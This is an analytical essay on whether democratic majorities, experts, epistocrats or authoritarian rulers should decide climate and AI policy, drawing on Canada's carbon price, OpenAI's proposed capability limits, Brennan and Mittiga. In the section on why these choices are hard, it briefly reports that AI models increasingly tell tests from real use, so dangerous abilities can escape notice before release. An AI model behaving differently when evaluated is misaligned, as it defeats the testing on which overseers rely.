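# Can democratic majorities be trusted with long-run technology and climate policy? Democracy, rule by experts, and who should control powerful AI

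## The question and the main ways of deciding

Democracies settle public questions by giving every adult an equal vote, occasionally on the question itself but far more often on who will decide it. Political theorists have argued since ancient Greece about whether this is a good way to make difficult decisions, and climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) have revived the argument. Both require choices that impose burdens early, have results that come late or are hard to understand, and may be impossible for later governments to undo. Some writers conclude that majorities handle such choices badly and that experts, independent agencies or strong rulers should have more say. Others answer that only an equal vote gives these decisions legitimacy, meaning a right to bind everyone, or that democracies are better at noticing and correcting their mistakes.

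### Two decisions

From 2019 Canada charged households for the carbon in the fuel they burned. The price began at 20 dollars a tonne and rose each year. By early 2025 it added 17.6 cents to a litre of petrol and was due to rise to 95 dollars a tonne, according to MoneySense's *Why Canada is ending the consumer price on carbon*. The federal government returned all the money, mostly as rebates to households. The last rebate, in April 2025, gave a family of four between 220 dollars in Nova Scotia and 456 dollars in Alberta, according to the Government of Canada's *Removing the consumer carbon price, effective April 1, 2025* (2025). That month the government cut the household price to zero and kept only the price on large industrial emitters.

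The European Union has run into similar trouble before its own scheme has begun. It planned to put a carbon price on petrol, diesel and heating fuel in 2027, but postponed this to 2028 for fear of price rises that would hit low-income households hardest. Pressure for a further delay has grown since the Iran war pushed up energy prices, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Merz urges EU to stick to 2028 start of carbon price* (2026). Eight member states oppose a further delay, arguing that it would prolong dependence on imported fossil fuels, according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries draw battle lines over future of carbon market* (2026).

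The AI decision is about how fast to develop the technology. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of the AI company OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They want developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to agree on limits to how far such systems may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no company understood how to align and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

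A limit of this kind has drawbacks from the first day. It could delay benefits such as new medicines and stronger infrastructure, which OpenAI itself lists among the things advanced AI could bring sooner, and any developer that ignored the limit would gain on those that kept to it. If the limit works, it prevents a disaster, but nobody will be able to show that the disaster would have happened.

### Why these choices are hard for any government

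The danger from climate change builds over decades, and people must pay for prevention long before the harm is plain. The benefits of prevention are also slow to show. In *Delayed emergence of a global temperature response after emission mitigation*, Samset, Fuglestvedt and Lund (2020) simulated global temperature with and without emission cuts starting in 2020. They included the climate's natural year-to-year swings and asked when a standard statistical test would tell the two series apart. If the world had cut carbon dioxide emissions by 5 per cent every year, the difference would have emerged in 2044. Even if it had stopped emitting carbon dioxide altogether in 2020, the difference would not have emerged until 2033. The 5 per cent path has a large benefit, avoiding about 0.74 °C of warming by 2100 compared with a middling emissions path. But voters would have gone through six four-year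 terms before the global temperature record could confirm that the cuts they paid for had any effect.

Climate scientists dispute how firm these dates are. In *Uncertainty in near-term temperature evolution must not obscure assessments of climate mitigation*, Lanson, Pfleiderer and colleagues (2022) replied that the analysis does not fully support all the conclusions drawn from it. In *Earlier emergence of a temperature response to mitigation by filtering annual variability*, Samset, Zhou and colleagues (2022) showed that the effect becomes visible sooner once researchers remove the influence of shifting sea-surface temperatures.

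In *Governing for the long term*, the political scientist Alan Jacobs (2011) examines when elected governments accept burdens now for benefits later. He describes three obstacles. Voters have limited attention, so a politician who imposes a visible burden takes an electoral risk; long-run effects are complex and therefore hard to predict; and governments may lack the institutional capacity to carry out such policies. A government that avoids these policies for fear of losing votes is often accused of short-termism, which means giving the near future more weight than one's own considered aims, or fairness to later people, would justify. The accusation is sometimes unfair, because a family that cannot pay this winter's heating bill has good reason to care about this winter.

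AI may cause harm quickly, while the evidence comes slowly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If governments act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Testing does not remove the difficulty. Models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed until after release.

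Technical complexity makes a policy's benefits harder to understand than its costs. Anyone can understand an extra 17.6 cents on a litre of petrol, but the warming it avoids has to be estimated with a climate model. OpenAI prefers to measure its limits by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Few voters or legislators could tell from such a score whether a proposed limit was strict or lax.

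Many of the people affected have no vote either. Canadian emissions warm other countries, and much of the harm will fall on people not yet born. A few companies build the frontier AI models that will affect everyone else. Higher turnout or better-informed voters at home would not give these people a say.

Another difficulty is that some decisions have effects that cannot be reversed. According to a commentary in Project Syndicate, democracies pride themselves on being able to revisit every decision, which gives the losers of an election a reason to keep taking part. But if a government does too little about the climate, the damage remains even if its successor does more. Some researchers fear worse from AI, including human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, which they call existential risk. Irreversibility counts against insulated rulers as well as slow voters, because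 a committee of experts can also make a permanent mistake, and fewer people may have been in a position to object beforehand.

### Facts, goals and power

None of these difficulties is unique to democracy, so listing them does not show that someone other than the majority should decide. People who argue about who should decide often treat three questions as one: who judges the facts, who sets the goals, and who holds the power to decide and enforce.

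For a carbon price, the facts include how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes and how far drivers cut back when petrol costs more. The goals include how much hardship to accept now for the sake of later people, and which households should bear it. Power belongs to whoever can set, collect and abolish the price. For AI, the facts include whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, and the goals include how capable machines ought to become, which Altman and Brockman leave to society. They say almost nothing about power. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they don't specify where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

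A natural way to divide the work is for experts to establish the facts and citizens to choose the goals. Pirsoul and Smith defend this division in *Technocracy will Not Save Us, but More Democracy Might*, using the example of COVID-19. Scientists could explain how the virus spread, but weighing health against freedom or income depended on values, and Pirsoul and Smith argue that democratic processes should settle such questions. Bengio and colleagues keep to the same division in their assessment of AI, which makes no specific policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to the assessment, and its advisory panel included nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

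The boundary is less clear than it looks. Samset and colleagues counted an effect as having emerged once at least two-thirds of their simulated runs passed a conventional significance test. That is a reasonable standard for a journal article, but a government deciding whether to keep a costly policy might sensibly accept weaker proof or demand stronger, depending on which mistake it thought worse. How much evidence should trigger a limit on AI also depends on which mistake seems worse. Experts who say "we do not know enough yet" have often already made a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

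Still, the three questions are distinct enough to reveal a common gap in reasoning. If voters misunderstand climate physics, they have reason to get the physics from somebody else. Whether the physicists should also choose how much to spend requires a further argument, and whether they should be able to compel obedience requires another. Giving experts the power to compel also has practical problems. Another Project Syndicate commentary acknowledges the temptation to hand decarbonisation to the best scientists and engineers, but argues that popular resistance and lost trust would almost certainly cancel the gains.

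### Plato, Mill, Lippmann and Dewey

The most famous image used to argue for rule by those who know comes from Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC. A ship's owner is strong but rather deaf and short-sighted, and knows little about sailing. The sailors quarrel over the helm, although none has studied navigation and they deny that it can be taught. They dismiss the one true navigator, who watches the seasons and the stars, as a useless stargazer. Plato suggests that governing a city takes skill, just as steering a ship does. The philosopher Renford Bambrough objected in the 1950s that a navigator knows how to reach a port, but the passengers choose which port to sail to. Plato would not have accepted this objection, because he held that people with the proper training could also know which goals were right.

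John Stuart Mill proposed a compromise in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wanted to extend the vote to nearly all adults, including women, but not to people on poor relief or those who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic. People with more education or more demanding occupations would get extra votes, but wealth itself would not entitle anyone to them. Mill also wanted to limit the extra votes so that the educated could not outvote the rest of the community and legislate for their own class.

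The American journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that education could do enough. In *Public Opinion* (1922) he argued that citizens act on simplified pictures of a world too large for them to observe, and he proposed bureaus of specialists to supply officials with organised facts. *The Phantom Public* (1925) left ordinary voters little to do except support or remove the people in charge. The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis, but in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) he argued that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. He thought experts cut off from the public would become a class with interests of their own, and he wanted better public discussion and better reporting of social research. Dewey's point applies well to a fuel charge, which households feel at once, but less well to harms that other people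 will feel in fifty years.

### The range of answers

Modern proposals fall into a handful of types, which differ mainly in who holds the final power.

- In a referendum, all voters decide the question itself.
- An elected legislature decides on the voters' behalf. Voters can dismiss its members at the next election, but they choose between parties and candidates and seldom between single policies.
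- An independent agency is a public body that carries out a task set by law, with protection from day-to-day direction by elected politicians. Many central banks work this way.
- A citizens' assembly consists of ordinary people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear evidence, deliberate, and then recommend or decide.
- Under epistocracy, the law gives more political power to people it judges more knowledgeable. Mill's extra votes are an early design.
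- Under emergency or authoritarian rule, a leader or a central state acts with few checks, for a declared period or indefinitely. Authoritarian environmentalism is the version that makes environmental policy in this way, with little public participation.
- Under company control, the firms that build a technology decide how fast to develop it and who may use it for what, within whatever the law requires.

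Two broader terms overlap with the categories in this list. In a technocracy, decisions are made by people chosen for their technical expertise rather than by election. The term can describe a whole political system or one agency inside a democracy. Elite-led decision-making is a wider term, meaning that a small group decides because of its office, wealth, expertise or ownership, whether or not its members understand the issue. For example, the head of an AI company may know a great deal about training models but no more than anyone else about how a society should share out the results.

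Real systems mix these types. Canada's elected parliament passed the carbon-pricing law but left the level of the fuel charge to cabinet regulation, so ministers could raise or end the charge without a new vote in parliament. In the European Union, an appointed Commission proposes changes to the carbon market, which the elected Parliament and the member states then negotiate. Companies still largely control frontier AI, though no longer entirely. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing their models' risks. Most such measures were voluntary, but a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law.

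### What majorities want and what governments do

Existing democracies do not always do what the majority wants, so their record is not the record of majority rule. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, two American political scientists, concluded in 2014 that economic elites and business groups have a substantial independent influence on United States policy, and average citizens little or none. Bashir (2015) argued that their statistical test underestimates the influence of average citizens, who in the same data got their way about as often as the rich when the two disagreed. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Persson and Sundell, 2023) suggests that the bias toward the rich is modest across countries.

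Policy can also differ from what both the general public and the affluent want. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Does popular influence over policy lead to good outcomes?*, a summary of Swedish research, reports that governments enact less redistribution, and fewer harsh penalties and immigration restrictions, than public support would predict. Policy is therefore closer to the views of the affluent, but even if governments had followed the top earners exactly, there would have been more of all these measures.

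When a democracy fails to act on climate change, the blame may lie with voters who refused to pay or, as the first Project Syndicate commentary argues, with influential players who vetoed what the majority supported. Canada's carbon price fits neither explanation neatly. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning research institute, says that the vast majority of households received more in rebates than they paid, and that politicians found the tax a convenient target once inflation rose. By this account, the government removed an unpopular charge and left most families with less money.

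Following public opinion more closely would not necessarily serve the future either. Lindqvist, Persson and Sundell (2025) combined international surveys with fiscal statistics and found that people generally favour more spending in most areas and lower taxes for most citizens. In countries where policy follows those opinions, deficits grow and debt accumulates. The surveys never required anyone to balance a budget, so they do not conclude that the public is irrational. Their finding describes what happens when a government adds up separate wishes, and people might choose differently if they had to weigh those wishes against each other.

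## The case for giving the uninformed less say

Lindqvist and colleagues stopped short of calling the public irrational, but several economists and philosophers judge voters more harshly. They argue that a large election gives each voter almost no reason to learn about policy or think about it honestly, and gives politicians good reason to neglect consequences that arrive after the next election. Some would therefore replace the equal vote with epistocracy. The idea also has supporters outside academic journals. Johnson and Patel (2026) published *Not Everyone Deserves a Vote* in the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, on 3 November 2026, the day of the American midterm elections.

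### Why a sensible person may not study politics

The American economist Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) why many voters know little about policy. Learning about it takes up their own time, and they benefit only if their vote changes the result, which almost never happens in a large electorate. People with better uses for their time therefore stay uninformed, which is reasonable from their own point of view. Economists call this rational ignorance. The same person may spend weeks comparing mortgages, because they would have to pay for a bad choice themselves.

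Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, used state polls a week before the 2008 presidential election to estimate the chance that a single vote would decide it. For each state, they multiplied the chance that the state would be necessary for victory by the chance that its vote would be tied if it was. They put the average American's chance of deciding the election at 1 in 60 million. In the four states where a vote mattered most, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

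If the better candidate's victory is worth 6,000 dollars to you, a vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election is worth a hundredth of a cent. The law professor Ilya Somin (2026), in *Liberalism's Uneasy Relationship with Democracy*, uses the same odds to argue that most people are right to spend very little time on politics. In Canada, a household that wanted to know whether its carbon rebate exceeded what the carbon charge cost it had to add up its fuel bills and guess how much the charge had raised other prices. That was hardly worth the trouble if the answer would only improve one vote.

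A vote has a much higher expected value if voters care about other people. If the better candidate would bring a gain of 100 dollars to each of 300 million people, the total is 30 billion dollars, and a 1 in 60 million chance of securing it is worth 500 dollars. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) use similar reasoning in *Voting as a Rational Choice* to argue that concern for others can make voting rational even in very large elections. The philosopher Toby Ord supports them in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) with a short proof that, unless the result is a foregone conclusion, the chance of casting the deciding vote cannot fall much below one divided by the number of voters. The chance is smaller in a bigger country, but more people stand to gain.

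Somin once assumed that voters value a benefit to a fellow citizen at a thousandth of the same benefit to themselves, which would cut the 500 dollars to 50 cents. Lindgren, in *Rational Voting*, pointed out that even this implies startling generosity, since a voter who would pay 5,000 dollars for a personal benefit would have to be willing to pay about 1.5 billion dollars for everyone else to receive the same benefit.

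Altruism also gives people a stronger reason to vote than to inform themselves. If a few evenings of reading raised your chance of picking the better candidate by five percentage points, the reading would be worth 25 dollars (5 per cent of the 500 dollars), nearly all of it to other people. Some citizens will make that effort, but Downs's argument doesn't require everyone to be ignorant.

### Why more information may not help

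The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters have little reason to use information well, so remedying rational ignorance by making information easier to get would not be enough. Beliefs can be comforting or flattering, or show loyalty to a group. In private life, people usually suffer for their false beliefs, as when a builder misjudges the strength of a beam. But a voter's false belief has almost no consequences for that voter, because one vote is very unlikely to change the result. Voters can therefore believe whatever they would like to be true, which Caplan calls rational irrationality.

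Someone who moderates a partisan opinion after reading the evidence may even lose friends over it. Somin compares people who follow politics closely to sports fans, who may know a great deal but enjoy cheering for their side and judge every disputed decision in its favour.

The errors matter most when voters share them. If as many people overestimate the cost of a carbon price as underestimate it, their mistakes roughly cancel out in a referendum. But when nearly everyone overestimates the cost, the mistakes don't cancel out, and a politician who wants to win has to campaign on the mistaken figure. According to a Cato Institute review of this literature, the errors do run in one direction. Surveys and experiments are needed to establish whether voters err in this way, since the mechanism shows only that elections do little to discourage it.

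### Why politicians look to the next election

Even a well-informed public would face a problem of timing, which William Nordhaus modelled in "The Political Business Cycle" (1975). A government can stimulate the economy before an election, which lowers unemployment quickly but raises inflation more slowly. Voters judge by the recent past and reward the government for the jobs. After the election, the government tightens policy to control inflation, and the cycle begins again.

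Nordhaus's voters at least live through the inflation, and they may learn to anticipate the trick. With climate change, many of the people who will be harmed are children or not yet born. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, the philosophers Porter and Gibbons (2024) make it a central charge against democracy that politicians can win votes with benefits today and leave the harm to people who will never be able to punish them. Politicians also often depend on money from organisations that want them to concentrate on the near term.

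Caring less about the future is sometimes reasonable, though. Suppose a policy costs 100 dollars now and returns 300 dollars in 20 years. Economists compare the two using a discount rate, the percentage by which they mark down a benefit for each year of delay. At 3 per cent, the future 300 dollars is worth 300 ÷ 1.03²⁰, or 166 dollars today, which is well above the policy's cost. At 8 per cent it is worth only 64 dollars, and the policy loses money. The policy breaks even at about 5.6 per cent. A family paying 20 per cent on a credit card therefore has good reason to refuse it, while a government that can borrow at 3 per cent has much less excuse. A politician who faces re-election in four years may discount the return even more heavily than the family does, because voters will bear the whole cost before the election and see the return only long after it.

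### Brennan's competence principle

These mechanisms might explain why elections produce bad policy, but they do not show that anyone should lose a vote. That conclusion needs a moral premise, which Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, supplies in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011). He starts with a criminal trial in which the jurors ignore the evidence, follow a bizarre conspiracy theory, or convict the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that the defendant has no duty to accept such a verdict and that the state should not enforce it, even if it happens to be correct.

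Brennan draws the competence principle from such cases. Under this principle, it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, as a result of a decision by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body. The same is true if a generally competent body decides incompetently or unreasonably. The principle applies to how a body makes each decision, regardless of the outcome, so a jury's good record in other trials does not excuse carelessness in yours.

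Brennan next applies the principle to governments, whose decisions, like those of courts, are momentous and backed by force. He then extends it to voters, because they choose who governs. He sees a vote as a small share of power over other people, and thinks an ignorant voter has no more right to it than an ignorant juror has to serve on a jury. *Against Democracy* (2016), the book that made the argument famous, concludes that citizens have a right to competent government and that universal suffrage too often violates it. In the earlier article, Brennan is more guarded about the alternative. He accepts that the distribution of power should be justifiable to every qualified point of view and that epistocracy seems to fail this test, and he claims only that restricting the vote would be the smaller injustice. A separate question is whether knowing more can give anyone authority over others,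 which the philosopher David Estlund denies.

The jury comparison is a good reminder that a careless vote affects other people, but it is less helpful as an argument for a voter exam. American courts pick ordinary people at random, remove those who show bias, and require the rest to hear the evidence and debate it, without testing their knowledge of law. If a jury misbehaves, the usual remedy is a new trial before another ordinary jury. A citizens' assembly follows that model more closely than a voter exam does.

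A jury also delivers the verdict itself, while most voters only choose among candidates. Brookings' *Rise of the Libertarian technocrats* objects that voters are not really "the boss", because legislatures, courts and agencies stand between an election and a law. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* accepts Brennan's concern but puts most of the duty on political parties. If every party on the ballot has a sound programme, a voter needs to know very little to choose competently.

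### Exams, extra votes, vetoes and enlightened preferences

Brennan does not want philosopher-kings. Writing in the Los Angeles Times (2016), Brennan proposes to keep constitutional rights, judicial review and widespread political power, and to change how votes count. The main designs are these:

- A voter exam would admit only those who pass to the polls. It might reuse the American citizenship test, or require adequate marks in the economics and political science exams that American high-school students can take for university credit.
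- Extra votes would go to people who pass, while everyone else kept one. This resembles Mill's scheme.
- An epistocratic veto would let a council of people who had passed a competence test strike down laws but not make them. Caplan has suggested giving the White House's Council of Economic Advisers a veto over "uneconomical" legislation.
- Under enlightened preference voting, everyone votes, takes a short test and states their age, income, sex and so on. Statisticians then estimate what a population with the same make-up would have chosen if it had been better informed, and the government acts on the estimate.

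The designs can diverge widely. In a hypothetical country, half the voters live in the countryside and half in cities, and they vote on a carbon price.

| | Share who pass the test | Support among those who pass | Support among those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural voters | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| Urban voters | 50% | 70% | 50% |

In an ordinary referendum, the carbon price loses with 42.5 per cent of the vote. If people who pass the test have two votes each, it still loses, with about 48 per cent. If only they can vote, it wins with 63 per cent, partly because urban voters then outnumber rural ones by five to two. Enlightened preference voting gives each group a weight equal to its half of the population and assumes that all its members would vote like those who passed. The carbon price then wins with 57.5 per cent.

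Brennan prefers this last kind of design for dealing with unequal pass rates, but it depends on the doubtful assumption that knowledge explains why people who pass the test hold different views. Rural people who pass may also be richer or drive less, and may support the carbon price for those reasons instead. Statisticians can adjust for the differences they have measured, but others will remain. The losing side, despite having won more votes, would also have to accept defeat because of a model that few of them could check.

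A veto is poorly suited to slow-moving risks. The council can only block laws, so it could not have introduced a carbon price in Canada. It might have stopped the government from abolishing one, but a different council might have blocked the law that introduced it.

### Porter and Gibbons on existential risk

Brennan is mostly concerned with ordinary bad government. Porter and Gibbons ask what follows if bad government might lead to human extinction, and they argue from premises that many defenders of the equal vote accept. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. These imaginary people, "the parties in the original position", know general facts about politics and psychology but not their own class, talents or generation. Because they do not know their generation,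 they must choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Rawls thought they would insist on a set of equal basic liberties, including an equal vote.

Porter and Gibbons reply that the parties would care greatly about existential risk, because no generation would want its predecessors to have followed principles that left it dead or permanently oppressed. Rawls held that a society has to meet basic needs before its other liberties are worth much, and people need to be alive to use any of them. Porter and Gibbons cite Ord's estimate that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century is about 1 in 6, and they think the parties would be greatly concerned even if the true figure were several times lower.

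The parties would also know that most of these risks are remote, individually unlikely and hard to understand. Grasping the danger from an AI system with the wrong goals, for example, takes some computer science and decision theory. Nobody can wait for a catastrophe and then compare how different political systems coped, so the best available evidence is how well a system promotes informed, rational and long-term decisions in general. Ignorance, irrationality and short-termism all make democracies worse at this, so the parties have grounds to doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk. That gives them some reason to stop treating the equal vote as a requirement of justice and to let societies try other systems. Porter and Gibbons call this political experimentalism.

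Any experiment with unequal political power would have to respect the rest of Rawls's principles, including freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity, and the inequality would have to benefit those who ended up with less power. These conditions exclude dictatorship. Porter and Gibbons mention epistocracy and rule by lot as candidates but do not claim to know that either would work. They call their reason for experimenting significant but not necessarily decisive, and they do not weigh Rawls's main argument for the equal vote, that it supports citizens' self-respect.

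Porter and Gibbons also consider whether reforms such as appointing an ombudsman for future generations or giving younger people's votes more weight could make democracy safe enough. They answer that these might only replace ignorant short-termism with ignorant long-termism, because a voter can care deeply about the future and still misjudge what would protect it.

### Is an untried system a good bet?

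Porter and Gibbons illustrate their reasoning with a man called Forrest, who has a few minutes to bet on some horse races. One horse hobbles past with three legs in casts. Forrest has not seen the others, but he has reason to doubt that this one will win all the races, or any of them.

Forrest's inference works because most racehorses are fit, but political systems have a less encouraging record. Porter and Gibbons do not deny that today's democracies outperform today's authoritarian states. They reply that a liberal non-democracy would be a different kind of system from those states, and that democracies may owe their success to liberal institutions such as secure rights rather than to elections. Both points could be true, but Forrest would still not know whether the other horses are injured too.

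Epistocracy has been tried in limited forms. From 1893 to 1919, Belgium gave extra votes to men with higher diplomas, but also to men with property. Until 1950, Britain let university graduates elect their own members of parliament in addition to casting their ordinary vote. Neither example is much evidence about existential risk, though Belgium's shows how easily a system that rewards knowledge can also reward wealth.

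The number of faults in a political system is also a poor guide to how well it performs. In *Finding the Epistocrats*, Kogelmann (2022) compares a car with five potentially fatal defects to a car with two. The second is more dangerous if its two defects cause accidents more often than the other car's five. Similarly, an exam might remove ignorant and irrational voters but leave an electorate that more often votes for its own advantage. Kogelmann claims only that nobody has the evidence to rule this out. In *Against Democracy*, Brennan likewise concedes that the choice between the systems is partly an empirical question that the book cannot fully answer.

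A deeper difficulty is the word "always", because it is doubtful that any institution always minimises existential risk. Free speech may not, since somebody could publish instructions for making a dangerous virus. If that doubt is a reason to stop treating the equal vote as a requirement of justice, it is also a reason to stop treating free speech as one. Porter and Gibbons anticipate this objection and accept that other liberties might also have to go if they hindered survival. Readers who find that unacceptable may prefer to reject the premise and demand evidence that a particular alternative is safer before they demote a basic right.

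That evidence would be hard to get from experiments. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century amounts to a risk of about 3.6 per cent over 20 years, if the danger is spread evenly. If the whole world adopted a system that halved this risk, the chance of getting through a 20-year trial without a catastrophe would rise from about 96 per cent to 98 per cent, so there would probably be no catastrophe under either system. A trial in a single country would reveal even less, because that country would share most of the danger with everyone else. Researchers would have to use substitute measures, such as pandemic preparations or spending on research, which would be useful but would leave the original question open.

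People also need a way to end an experiment that fails. The philosopher Zwolinski (2026), in *Democracy Belongs on the List*, sees democracy's distinctive function as keeping power contestable, so that people can peacefully remove those who hold it. Citizens who lose their votes in an experiment no longer have the ordinary means of ending it.

### Who writes the exam, and who passes it

To address the worry about who would write the exam, Brennan suggests using an existing test that people already accept. Alternatively, voters could choose the standard, because people who cannot judge trade policy may still know what makes a good voter. But from the 1890s to the 1960s, officials in the American South used literacy tests to stop black citizens from voting, and they had wide discretion over what to ask and whom to pass. Brennan condemns such exclusions and argues that a bad reason for excluding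 people does not discredit every reason. Yet those officials also said they were testing competence, and any government that controls a pass mark can change it. Brennan expects fewer abuses in low-corruption countries such as Denmark and New Zealand, but these are already among the better governed, so they may have the least to gain.

Even an honest examiner would struggle to design a suitable exam. Brennan treats support for free trade as typical of well-informed voters. Farrell, Mercier and Schwartzberg (2023) complain in *The New Libertarian Elitists* that critics like Brennan end up counting as knowledgeable those who believe in neoclassical economics and efficient markets. Gunn (2019) adds in *Against Epistocracy* that social scientists often disagree with one another, which makes it hard to say whose answers should count as correct. An exam could keep to settled facts, such as which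 party controls Congress, but knowing these would not help anyone judge a climate model or a proposed limit on AI. An exam hard enough to help with such questions would leave so few voters that the result would be close to technocracy.

Gunn's most damaging point is that voters who passed a factual test might make errors as harmful as those of the present electorate, because political knowledge tends to go with ideological dogmatism. Somin's account of political fans suggests that if ordinary people have no practical reason to study politics, many of those who study it anyway do so because they enjoy taking sides. In *Against Democracy*, Brennan calls the apathetic "hobbits", the partisans "hooligans" and the rare dispassionate thinkers "vulcans". A factual test would exclude many hobbits but admit well-read hooligans.

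Passing the exam would not change a voter's incentives very much either. If a tenth of the electorate passed, Ord's rule suggests that each vote would be roughly ten times as likely to decide the result. In the earlier calculation, the vote's value to the voter would rise from a hundredth of a cent to a tenth of a cent, so the voter would still lose almost nothing by indulging a comforting belief.

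Political knowledge still has value. In *Political Knowledge*, Ahlstrom-Vij argues that the standard tests measure a useful ability, that of connecting one's political goals with policies likely to achieve them. He uses statistical modelling to show that this ability can change how people choose. That is a good argument for helping voters learn, but it supports excluding uninformed voters only if those who remain will use their knowledge on behalf of the people excluded.

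Kogelmann doubts that any exam could find such people. It can test facts and reasoning, but everyone will claim to want what is right. If the state required regular volunteering as a sign of good character, people would volunteer just to get the vote, and eventually volunteering would be weak evidence of character. Brennan expects those who passed an exam in the United States today to be disproportionately white, well-off, educated, employed and male. Democracies have a milder form of this problem, since some groups vote less than others. Kogelmann replies that politicians know a group that seldom votes can still turn out when it is angry, while a group without the vote can't threaten to do so.

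Somin agrees with most of Brennan's diagnosis but, in *The promise and peril of epistocracy* (2019), doubts that anyone knows enough to make Brennan's remedy work. Somin would rather limit and decentralise government, so that ignorant majorities have less to decide. This is a reasonable answer for many local matters, but it does little for climate change, because each province's carbon emissions also affect its neighbours.

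These designs also don't solve the problem of timing. Voters who have passed an exam may understand climate physics better and care more about 2100, but the politicians they elect will still face re-election in a few years, and people not yet born will still have no vote. Critics who think elections themselves are the main obstacle have to look for someone who can act without waiting for voters' approval.

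## The case for emergency or authoritarian power

Since the late 1960s, some environmental writers have argued that to prevent a disaster, governments may have to restrict people's freedom without their consent. These writers disagree about who should rule and for how long, but they all believe that people will not accept the necessary limits in time if they are free to refuse them.

### The early eco-authoritarians

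The American biologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its best-known form in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). Ten herders share a pasture. An extra cow earns its owner 100 dollars but does 300 dollars' worth of damage to the grass, and all ten herders share that loss equally. The owner loses only 30 dollars, so he gains 70 dollars overall. If every herder adds a cow, each gains 100 dollars and loses 300. Hardin cared most about population growth, and declared the freedom to have children intolerable. But his remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected", a description that would cover a carbon tax passed by an elected parliament.

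The economist Robert Heilbroner doubted that majorities would agree to the changes that environmental limits would require. In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), he expected these limits to end industrial growth. Growth had let poor families become better off without taking anything from rich ones, so a capitalist country that stopped growing would have to fight over how to share its income. The richest fourth or fifth of American families would have to make sacrifices, according to the Kirkus review of the book, and poor countries with nuclear weapons might start "wars of redistribution". Heilbroner thought the change would probably "exceed the capabilities of representative democracy", in a passage that the review *Coping with the Future* quotes.

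William Ophuls, an American political scientist, used Plato's ship analogy in *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977). He argued that the more a society's position resembles a dangerous voyage, the stronger the case for giving command to the few who can sail. This partly avoids Bambrough's objection that the passengers should choose the port, since everyone on a sinking ship wants to reach land, though they may still disagree about who should make the sacrifices needed to get there.

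The most direct call for rule by scientists came in 2007, when David Shearman, an emeritus professor of medicine, and Joseph Smith, who trained in philosophy, published *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy*. They expected liberal democracy to fail on climate change and give way to authoritarian government, so they thought it worth preparing a better form of it. Hulme (2025), in *My 2007 ‘Climate Book of the Year’*, describes their plan for a ruling class of "eco-elites", trained at a new kind of university. They looked at the Catholic Church, feudalism, communism and Singapore as examples of strong government, but none appealed to them. According to their publisher, ABC-CLIO, they also did not claim that existing authoritarian states were better at cutting emissions, so the kind of rulers they recommended was untested. Hulme points out that they wavered too, proposing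 a "reformed democracy" instead in a later chapter.

All these writers assumed that safety would require painful limits on consumption. If clean energy lets people keep most of what they now enjoy, voters have less reason to reject climate policy. But some voters will reject even a modest burden, as Canada's government found with its household carbon price.

### Mittiga's argument from safety

The early writers said little about what would give an authoritarian government the right to rule. In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, the political theorist Ross Mittiga (2021) tries to answer this by distinguishing two kinds of legitimacy.

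A government has foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe. It must secure food, water and shelter, prevent avoidable catastrophes and repel invaders. It must also be able to keep doing so. A government can therefore lack foundational legitimacy even if its country is peaceful today, because it is undermining the country's future security.

Contingent legitimacy depends on whether a government uses its power in ways that the people it governs can accept. In today's democracies, most people think this requires elections and individual rights. Earlier societies cared more about a ruler's religion or ancestry, and Mittiga expects the standard to change again.

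In normal times a government can both keep people safe and respect their democratic rights. When an emergency forces a choice, Mittiga argues that safety comes first, because people cannot exercise rights or take part in elections if their society has collapsed. This is a good reason to put survival ahead of any particular election, but it does not settle smaller trade-offs. A policy that prevents a tenth of a degree of warming may save many lives even if democracy would survive without it, and people often accept some danger for the sake of freedom. Mittiga considers Patrick Henry's demand of 1775, "give me liberty or give me death", and replies that Henry was rejecting oppression in normal conditions. This reply is weak because Henry was urging Virginians to prepare for war.

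COVID-19 is the main modern example. Democracies postponed elections, banned gatherings and restricted movement, usually without losing basic legitimacy in their citizens' eyes. Mittiga reasons that because climate change is a graver threat to public safety, it may justify similar measures.

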